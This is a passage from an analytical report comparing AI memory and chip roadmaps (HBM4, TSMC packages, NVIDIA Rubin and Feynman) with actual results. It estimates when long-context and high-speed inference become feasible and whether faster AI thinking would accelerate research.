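The forecasters apparently expected HBM4 to bring little extra speed. They put its arrival in 2028 and gave eight stacks a total of 6.6 TB/s, or about 0.8 TB/s each, which is the speed of standard HBM3. HBM4 arrived two years earlier than they forecast, at three times the speed. They also assumed that no GPU would use more than 700 watts before 2034, but NVIDIA rates the B200 at around 1,000. They made the forecast in the year ChatGPT appeared and could not have known how much customers would soon pay for power, cooling and faster memory.

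The IRDS section "From Scarce Memory to Abundance" argued that memory would begin to advance faster than computation because makers can stack it in layers. Memory bandwidth has outpaced 16-bit arithmetic since the H100, but capacity has not, and memory was scarce in 2026.

KAIST TERALAB, the laboratory behind the current projection, also underestimated memory speeds in an earlier forecast, published when HBM2E was the newest memory. It expected HBM3 stacks to deliver 512 GB/s, but those on the H100 deliver 670 GB/s. It expected pins to reach 8 gigabits a second with HBM5, but HBM4 has already passed that speed.

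The laboratory was too optimistic about stacking. It had planned 24 layers for HBM5, but its newer projection gives HBM5 16 and doesn't reach 24 until HBM7 in 2035. Its director, Joungho Kim, proposed in 2017 that the number of layers in stacked chips doubles about every two years. That rule would have taken HBM from eight layers on the A100 in 2020 to 64 in 2026, but Rubin has 12.

### How company plans did

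#### TSMC

In 2024, TSMC promised a 5.5-reticle package with up to twelve stacks of HBM4 for 2025 or 2026. TSMC met this date. The package was in mass production by May 2026, and more than 98% of the finished units worked. AMD's MI455X, which went on sale two months later, has twelve HBM4 stacks.

TSMC has delayed SoW-X, a system the size of a whole wafer. TSMC (2025) planned volume production for 2027, but a year later TrendForce reported a target of 2029 for the version with HBM, which should have room for up to 64 stacks.

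TSMC's next milestone is the 9.5-reticle package, due in volume production in 2027. TSMC says it has cut the development time for each CoWoS generation from about two years to one, a pace it will need to reach 14 reticles by 2028.

#### Rubin

NVIDIA planned Rubin for 2026, and by August that year systems were running at cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Google. TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* reports that Rubin's memory bandwidth target rose from 13 TB/s in March 2025 to 20.5 TB/s that September and 22 TB/s in January 2026, and that NVIDIA lowered the figure to 19.2 TB/s in September 2026 without an announcement. The final figure is 13% below the January target but 48% above the first.

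The cuts differ between products. NVIDIA's standard server with eight Rubin GPUs lost 26% of its memory bandwidth and now has about 16 TB/s of bandwidth and 250 GB of memory per GPU. Bandwidth between GPUs fell by 17%. A buyer who planned around the January figures received the product in the expected year, but each token takes longer to generate than those figures implied.

#### Rubin Ultra

In March 2026, NVIDIA showed Rubin Ultra, which has four processor dies and 1 TB of HBM4E (Shilov, *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray*). It was due in 2027 in a new rack called Kyber, which holds 144 packages.

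Reports since then suggest that NVIDIA has changed almost all of this. SemiAnalysis reported in June that the company had cancelled the four-die version. It gave no reason, but Hardwareluxx names warping as the suspected cause. SemiAnalysis also reported that the Kyber rack would be delayed to 2028. In *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, Shilov (2026) quotes NVIDIA's reply that "our roadmap is intact" and notes that its chief executive did not address the rack.

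In August, *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* (Tom's Hardware) relayed a report by The Information that NVIDIA was testing versions of Rubin Ultra with 192 GB or 256 GB of memory, and others with HBM4 instead of HBM4E, because it was concerned that it could not buy enough memory. Li (2026), in *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs*, reports similar tests and adds that customers might have to rethink how many GPUs a large model needs.

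With less memory per GPU, customers would need more GPUs to run the same model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 800 GB of weights would fit on one Rubin Ultra as announced, three of today's Rubin GPUs, or five of the 192 GB version, with little or no space left for caches in each case. NVIDIA has not confirmed any of these designs, and companies often test versions they never sell. But if it released the 192 GB version in 2027, Rubin Ultra would arrive on schedule with less than a fifth of the announced memory and a third less than its predecessor.

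NVIDIA dropped Rubin CPX, a chip for processing long prompts, from its March 2026 roadmap but has apparently restored it. Schilling reports in *Mit HBM4 anstatt GDDR7* that the chip should now appear in early 2027, with HBM4 instead of the cheaper graphics memory in the original design.

#### Feynman

NVIDIA's March presentation revealed only two facts about the Feynman GPU, its stacked dies and custom memory, according to *「銅配線はまだ重要か？ 答えはYesだ」 NVIDIA CEOジェンスンが語った2028年ロードマップとNVLink 8の衝撃* (Ohara, 2026). The published figures for its memory capacity are guesses. Blocks and Files reports 400 to 500 GB of HBM5, while Tom's Hardware thinks a version of HBM4E could raise it above 1 TB.

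When NVIDIA announced its custom memory in September, it did not make clear which chip would use it. *Nvidia unveils custom high-bandwidth memory promising higher bandwidth and lower power use* (Amir, 2026) notes that the one customer NVIDIA named had not specified a chip. Six weeks later, HardverFokusz.hu connected the memory with Feynman. DonanımHaber's *Nvidia durmuyor* forecasts mass production of Feynman in the second half of 2028, but only if TSMC expands its chip-stacking lines, which have a target of 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027. On that schedule, most customers could not install Feynman before 2029.

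### A typical slip

The table collects the company plans with a clear date, including Sandisk's plan for high-bandwidth flash.

| Plan | First date | Latest date | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's 5.5-reticle package | 2025–2026 | 2026, in production | none |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 2026 | 2026, on sale | none, but 13% less bandwidth than the last target |
| Samples of Sandisk's flash | second half of 2026 | 2027 | up to about a year |
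| NVIDIA's Kyber rack | 2027 | 2028, unconfirmed | one year |
| TSMC's SoW-X with HBM | 2027 | 2029 | two years |

The median slip is up to a year. This is probably an underestimate, because the three late products don't exist yet and could slip again. Five cases are also too few for a reliable average, and news outlets report delays more often than on-time progress.

The two products that arrived on time were larger or faster versions of something already in volume production. The three late ones require a stack, rack or wafer-sized system that nobody has made in quantity before. For products like these, it is more reasonable to allow for a delay of one to two years. A package with 20 stacks would be new in both its size and its use of HBM5, so by this standard it would reach customers in 2029 or 2030 instead of 2028.

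A chip can arrive on time and still fall short of its roadmap. NVIDIA kept Rubin on schedule by accepting slower memory, and it may keep Rubin Ultra on schedule by installing less memory. A forecast of working memory therefore has to allow for cuts in capacity as well as delays, particularly while HBM is scarce.

The same allowance doesn't suit research projections, because the IRDS and KAIST underestimated bandwidth but overestimated capacity or the number of layers. If that pattern holds, stacks will reach 8 TB/s before KAIST's date of 2032, but stacks of 24 layers may come after 2035.

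## Estimates of when larger working memory and faster inference arrive

Roadmaps give dates for chips, but few people have published dates for the model capabilities those chips would allow. The most detailed attempt is part of *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project released in April 2025. In the scenario, AI systems take over AI research during 2027. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates how many copies of those systems a leading company could run and how fast they would think.

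### The speeds in AI 2027

Dean assumes that the company designs its own inference chip for 2027. The chip costs $600,000 and has 17.8 TB of HBM4E, a bandwidth of 720 TB/s and as much silicon as 60 H100 GPUs. The company's best model has ten trillion weights, which take up 5 TB at half a byte each.

Dean calculates inference speed for two extremes. In the first, each chip runs as many copies of the model as possible. It holds the model and 11 TB of caches, enough for 440 copies with 20,000 tokens each. Each pass reads all 16 TB, so each copy generates 45 tokens a second. In the second, ten chips share the model and run only ten copies, which makes each copy as fast as possible. Each pass reads 5.3 TB at a combined 7,200 TB/s, so each copy generates 1,350 tokens a second.

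The higher speed excludes synchronization time because Dean assumes that the links between chips are good enough. If each of his model's 250 layers needed three synchronizations, at LIMINAL's 1.5 microseconds each, the chips would wait 1.1 milliseconds per token, and the speed would fall to about 540 tokens per second.

His memory assumption is wrong in the opposite direction. It implies 1.25 MB of cache per token, about five times what Llama 3 405B needs at one byte per value. Some trillion-weight models with compressed caches need only about 35 KB per token, which would let each of the same 440 copies have a context of about 700,000 tokens.

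Dean's forecast lies between the extremes. He expects 300,000 copies running at 230 tokens a second in early 2027, and 600,000 at 430 tokens a second by the end of the year, when better algorithms will have shrunk the model to two trillion weights. In his summary he gives higher figures of a million copies thinking at 500 words a second, or 50 times human speed. At three-quarters of a word per token, his year-end speed of 430 tokens a second is only about 320 words a second, or 32 times human speed.

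#### What has come due

Some of Dean's hardware figures can now be compared with results.

| Quantity | Dean's forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| World stock of AI chips, end of 2025 | 18 million H100 equivalents | over 15 million |
| Yearly growth of that stock | 2.25-fold | 2.6- to 3.3-fold |
| 16-bit speed of NVIDIA's Rubin, quadrillion operations a second | 6 | 4 |
| Bandwidth of a leading NVIDIA GPU | 19.2 TB/s in 2027 | 19.2 TB/s in 2026 |
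| Memory of a leading NVIDIA GPU | 768 GB in 2027 | 288 GB in 2026 |
| Speed of the leading company's AI | 230 tokens a second in early 2027 | up to 750 in August 2026 |

The figure of 15 million H100 equivalents for the stock of chips comes from The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts growth at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts it at 2.6-fold for the year to the second quarter of 2026, measured in 8-bit arithmetic. At Li's lower rate, the stock would grow from 15 million to 39 million by the end of 2026 and 101 million a year later, close to Dean's 40 million and 100 million.

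Dean also expected the leading company to use about 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts, up from 1.9 in 2025.

As with older roadmaps, bandwidth has arrived early and capacity looks likely to arrive late. A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs already has more memory than Dean's imagined chip and almost twice its bandwidth. But at the rate Xie and colleagues give, about $1 million for 16 GPUs, the rack would cost about $4.5 million, more than seven times Dean's $600,000.

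OpenAI's Ultrafast service reached the forecast speed early, but only for a small group of customers and with a model whose size OpenAI hasn't disclosed. Running hundreds of thousands of copies at such speeds is much harder and isn't forecast until 2027.

#### The authors' revision

In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* found that quantitative progress across the whole scenario was at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Seven of the 15 graded predictions concern computing power. Weighting all 15 equally raised the average pace to 75%, which suggests that the compute forecasts held up better than the rest.

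At 65% of the pace, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of falling within 2027. The group's model gives mid-2028 to mid-2030 once it accounts for the slowdown the group expects in the growth of computing power and research staff. Members' own forecasts are later still, with Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding in 2029 and Eli Lifland's in the early 2030s. These revisions change the dates but don't include new estimates of how fast the AI systems would think.

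### Forecasts with a speed or a date, but not both

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* that AI systems don't have to run at human speed. Transistors switch far faster than neurons fire, and he says people judge future AI by the pace of today's chatbots only because they are used to it. He cites a programming task that a 70-billion-weight Llama model on Cerebras hardware completed in 1,500 milliseconds. He wouldn't be surprised if the task eventually took 10 milliseconds, about the time a virtual-reality headset takes to redraw its picture, but he doesn't say in what year that might happen.

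Branwen lists ten ways to make inference faster. Several concern hardware, such as higher clock speeds, weights built into the circuits, and computing with light. Most concern the model or the task, including shorter reasoning, fewer and wider layers, several attempts run in parallel, and a programming language that expresses a whole program in a few tokens.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on that second group. At 1,500 tokens a second, the original task took up to 2,250 tokens. With 80 layers and LIMINAL's 1.5-microsecond delay, the chips would spend 0.36 milliseconds synchronizing in every pass, so to finish in 10 milliseconds the model would have to write the program in at most 27 passes instead of up to 2,250. Faster chips could shorten each pass, but most of Branwen's 150-fold gain has to come from taking fewer passes.

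Epoch AI gives no dates for faster inference, but its rule that speed rises with the cube root of memory bandwidth implies a timetable. Bandwidth per GPU has grown by 45% a year, which would make models only 13% faster each year. Morph's *InferenceX, explained* lists a measured speed of 216 tokens a second for a single user of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, on B300 GPUs with an 8,000-token prompt. The same kind of service would reach 1,000 tokens a second in about 12 years under the cube-root rule, or in about four if speed rose in proportion to bandwidth.

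*AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) sets a research target, not a forecast, of making AI training and inference 1,000 times as efficient within ten years, which means doubling efficiency every year. It defines efficiency as useful results per joule, so the target can't be converted into tokens per second. The target is also far steeper than the hardware trend, since bandwidth growing 45% a year would increase 41-fold in ten years. Chen and colleagues therefore want new models as well as memory stacked with processors.

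JLW Newsletter's *AI Forecasting* relays a January 2026 prediction, made with 80% confidence, that context windows would level off at around a million tokens. GPT-6 Astra's window of 1.05 million tokens fits that prediction.

### Dates for three thresholds

None of these forecasts combines a context length, a speed and a model size. The dates below do, but they are this report's own calculations, not published forecasts, and depend on the assumptions given with them.

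The model resembles Kimi K2.6, the example in Epoch AI's supply estimate. Its trillion weights take up 500 GB, of which it uses 16 GB for each token. It has 61 layers, and its compressed cache stores 576 one-byte numbers per layer, or 35,136 bytes per token. With three synchronizations per layer, the formula for a single user is:

**time per token = (active weights + cache) ÷ usable bandwidth + 183 × synchronization delay**

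Usable bandwidth is 30% of the listed figure, as in Epoch AI's fit to real test runs.

Each threshold has two dates. The first demonstration is when someone publicly runs the model at that context or speed. Wide, affordable use is when any business can buy the service for at most about five times the ordinary price per token. The estimate puts the second date two years after the first, because Dean's tables show that use of the H100 and B200 peaks one to two years after launch.

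#### Ten million tokens in one package

Ten million tokens is about 7.5 million words. At Llama 3 405B's 258,048 bytes per token, a cache of that length takes up 2.6 TB. At 35,136 bytes per token it takes up 0.35 TB, and in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's format it takes up 9 GB.

The 0.35 TB version fits in a package already on sale, AMD's MI455X, which has 432 GB. The trillion-weight model would have to sit on other packages. A model like V4.1-Flash, whose main weights take roughly 275 GB at half a byte each, would fit in one such package along with its own ten-million-token cache. Existing chips are therefore enough for the first demonstration. A developer still has to train a model for that length, and 2027 is a reasonable date.

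The context would be slow to use. Reading 0.35 TB takes the MI455X 15 milliseconds at its listed bandwidth, which allows 66 tokens a second, or 20 at the usable bandwidth. Filling the cache is also slow, because attention arithmetic grows with the square of the context length. Epoch AI's prefill formula gives about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations for ten million tokens, which would take a whole rack of GB200 GPUs about nine minutes, compared with a thousandth of a second for 8,000 tokens.

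Operators can move the caches of long conversations to cheaper memory, as SemiAnalysis notes, so they wouldn't have to reserve a package for every customer.

A package with 24 of KAIST's HBM5 stacks would hold 1.9 TB, too little for the 2.6 TB version of the cache. The earliest candidate for holding it is TSMC's wafer-sized system with up to 64 stacks, planned for 2029. Smaller packages reach 2.3 to 2.9 TB with HBM6 in 2032. Eight stacks of high-bandwidth flash would hold 4 TB sooner, but they would take 0.2 seconds to read this cache for each token.

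#### A thousand tokens a second

With a million tokens of context, the model reads 35 GB of cache and 16 GB of weights for each token. Synchronizations at 1.5 microseconds each take up 0.27 milliseconds of the one millisecond available. Reading the cache and weights in the remaining 0.73 milliseconds requires 70 TB/s of usable bandwidth, which 13 Rubin GPUs can supply. One rack therefore has far more bandwidth than a single user needs.

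The obstacle is the time between reads. If each synchronization takes 10 microseconds, as with NVIDIA's standard software, the waiting alone takes 1.8 milliseconds per pass. Epoch AI's fit to real systems gives a longer fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per pass, which caps the speed at 200 tokens a second, close to the 216 that Morph lists.

Specialised systems are already near the threshold. Cerebras has run an unnamed trillion-weight model at 981 tokens a second, although it hasn't published the context length. Computertrends' *Amazon představil Trainium3SR* reports that in December 2026 Amazon opened a limited preview of a system that runs prefill on its ordinary Trainium3 chip and decode on a new SRAM chip. Amazon says a coding model called Ergo reaches 2,200 tokens a second on it, compared with just over 400 on Trainium3 alone. It is hard to say how close this comes to the threshold without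 knowing Ergo's size and context length. A demonstration with a full million tokens of context in 2027 would still be a small step from these results.

Wide use depends on how many users each rack can serve. At 1,000 tokens a second, with a million tokens of context per user, a Rubin rack could serve five users at once and a GB200 or GB300 rack could serve two. All the GB200 and GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025 could serve about 96,000 users at once if they were used for nothing else. Epoch AI estimates that inference capacity grows 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, capacity would reach 3.8 million users by the end of 2028.

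A fast token costs only a little more than twice as much as a slow one. Five fast users receive 5,000 tokens a second in total, while a Rubin rack that gives each user 35 tokens a second produces about 11,000. The premium is this small because large batches save little when contexts are this long.

#### Ten thousand tokens a second

At 10,000 tokens a second, each token has a tenth of a millisecond. If each synchronization between chips takes 1.5 microseconds, the synchronizations needed for one pass through the model add up to almost three times that long, so even unlimited bandwidth would give only about 3,600 tokens a second. To reach 10,000, the model has to produce several tokens per pass.

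Speculative decoding with four-token drafts can approach an average of four tokens per pass only on predictable text such as code. Each pass may need up to five times as many expert weights, which raises the amount read to about 115 GB. At four tokens and 115 GB per pass, a Rubin rack would reach 10,000 tokens a second if each synchronization took no more than 0.67 microseconds, less than half the time assumed in LIMINAL.

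No company has published a roadmap for that delay, so this date is the least well supported of the three. Larger packages should shorten it because far fewer of them would have to exchange messages. Nine of TSMC's 24-stack packages with HBM5 would match the bandwidth of a 72-GPU rack. TSMC plans these packages for 2029, and a customer's product would follow about a year later.

Serving one user at 10,000 tokens a second would occupy the whole rack. If the rack instead served 576 ordinary customers, also using drafts, it could produce about 46,000 tokens a second in total, so each token for the single user would cost nearly five times as much.

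#### Three cases

If chipmakers meet their roadmaps, customers receive new packages about a year after TSMC's factories are ready. The late case adds one year for improved versions of existing products and two for systems that nobody has yet made in volume. In the third case, memory stays scarce until the end of 2030. A demonstration needs only one machine, so it still happens on time, but the two years of wider adoption can't begin until the shortage ends.

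Each cell gives the year of the first demonstration, then the year of wide, affordable use.

| Threshold | Roadmaps met | Roadmaps late | Supply short to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens in one package, compressed cache (0.35 TB) | 2027, 2029 | 2027, 2030 | 2027, 2032 |
| 10 million tokens in one package, Llama-style cache (2.6 TB) | 2030, 2034 | 2032, 2036 | 2030, 2034 |
| 1,000 tokens a second, a trillion weights, a million tokens | 2027, 2029 | 2028, 2030 | 2027, 2032 |
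| 10,000 tokens a second, same model and context | 2030, 2032 | 2032, 2034 | 2030, 2032 |

A shortage most affects services that are nearly ready, delaying their wide use by three years. It does not delay the later thresholds because they would take until 2032 or longer anyway. This would change if manufacturers responded to the shortage by leaving memory out of new packages, as NVIDIA has reportedly considered for Rubin Ultra.

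These dates are all when the hardware would allow a service. Developers may not offer it, just as Google went back from two million tokens to one million.

Growth in supply may also slow. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that counts memory and links between chips as well as arithmetic. By this measure, capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian account of the results. A GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200, but Vera Rubin has only about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300. The index also overstates what systems deliver, since a GB300 running the Kimi K3 model produced about half the calculated output.

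#### Which input moves the dates most

The size of the cache affects the estimates for memory more than any chip does. Shrinking it from 258,048 to 35,136 bytes per token brings wide use of a ten-million-token context forward by five years if roadmaps are met, while the usual roadmap slippage delays it by only one or two years.

For speed, it is the delay between reads. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time for a single user of the trillion-weight model, with a million tokens of context on a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs.

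| Assumption changed | Tokens a second |
|---|---|
| None (1.5 µs per synchronization, one token per pass) | 2,500 |
| Twice the bandwidth | 3,000 |
| Attention reads only selected entries, as in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3,200 |
| Llama-style cache | 1,100 |
| Four tokens per pass | 7,200 |
| 0.2 µs per synchronization | 6,300 |
| 10 µs per synchronization | 510 |
| A fixed delay of 5 ms per pass, as in Epoch AI's fit | 195 |

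Doubling the bandwidth increases speed by about a fifth. Varying the assumed delay changes speed by a factor of more than 30, and much of the delay comes from software that engineers could improve without a new chip. Inference could therefore reach the speed thresholds earlier than the roadmaps suggest, or still miss them on hardware that is fast enough according to its specifications.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of AI progress went wrong in a similar way. It was close on spending and the price of computation, but it assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year. The real figure was 200%, according to a review by the blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

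### Whether faster thought speeds up research

*AI 2027* attracted attention because it links these speeds to a sudden acceleration in AI research. Critics doubt that link, and could do so even if every hardware date were right.

The argument for speed is that some thinking can't be divided. A proof or a difficult piece of software may need a thousand steps that each depend on the last, so adding researchers won't shorten it. An AI system that thinks 50 times as fast as a person gets through a year of such work in about a week. Dean expects that from 2028 companies will favour speed over more copies, because each additional copy will contribute less.

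Branwen adds that speed can substitute for intelligence. A simple robot hand with a fast camera can win every game of rock-paper-scissors by reacting to its opponent's move. A fast model can likewise make ten attempts at a problem and keep the best, which he thinks could let it match a model about ten times as large.

Against this, research consists of more than thinking. Someone has to run experiments, and training a test model takes days or weeks however quickly its designers think. If s is the share of a project's time that faster thought can't shorten and k is the increase in thinking speed, then:

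**overall speedup = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ k)**

Dean takes human thought to be about ten words a second, so 1,000 tokens a second is 75 times human speed.

| Share of time that can't be shortened | 430 tokens a second | 1,000 tokens a second | 10,000 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 times as fast | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 7.8 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 24 | 43 | 88 |

Dean's budget reflects this limit. The share of the company's computing power that goes to experiments rises from 4% in 2024 to 35% in late 2027, while running the AI researchers takes only 6%. He doesn't devote more to running them because the company would then have plenty of researchers but too little computing power for their experiments.

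Defenders of *AI 2027* reply that better researchers get more out of the same chips, according to the Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's page *AI 2027*. About half of AI's progress from scaling since 2020 came from better algorithms. If algorithms improved tenfold while computing power stayed fixed, AI would still improve fivefold overall.

That argument assumes the tenfold improvement, which is disputed because researchers learn which algorithms work largely by testing them. But the formula is also too rigid, because it holds s constant. Researchers with a hundred times as long to think between experiments could choose smaller ones, stop bad runs early and learn more from each result. The main open question is how much that would reduce s, which nobody has measured. One could test this directly by giving two groups of AI researchers the same budget for experiments and running one group's models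 ten times as fast.

Speed alone can't account for the scenario's largest numbers. In Dean's table, AI research goes 50 times as fast in the third quarter of 2027, when the systems think at 360 tokens a second, or 27 times human speed. Even if s were zero, the rest of the speedup would have to come from having more researchers or better ones.

Research skill may be harder to achieve than larger memory or faster inference. According to Epoch AI's *Publications* page, the organisation tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and four other models on its own work in November 2026, and none met its standard for an employee. Faster inference helps little if a model chooses the wrong experiment. It could give the model time to check its choices, but the gains from longer reasoning have so far been uneven.

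Human decisions are a further limit. Dean's 600,000 copies would write about 258 million tokens a second. A person reads about ten a second, so reading it all would take 26 million people. Dean instead has a cheaper model check about half of the output. If a company wanted people to approve each major step, the time spent waiting for them would count towards s. Competition might push companies to delegate more of these approvals, which would require no change in hardware.

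The dates also weaken the link between chip roadmaps and AI timelines. The AI Futures Project's adjusted estimate is that coding will be fully automated by mid-2028. In all three cases, someone demonstrates 1,000 tokens a second by the end of that year, so slow inference is unlikely to delay that scenario. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second matters only if very little of a project's time is spent waiting. If experiments and approvals take up a tenth of the time, that tenfold increase raises the overall speedup from 8.9 to 9.9.
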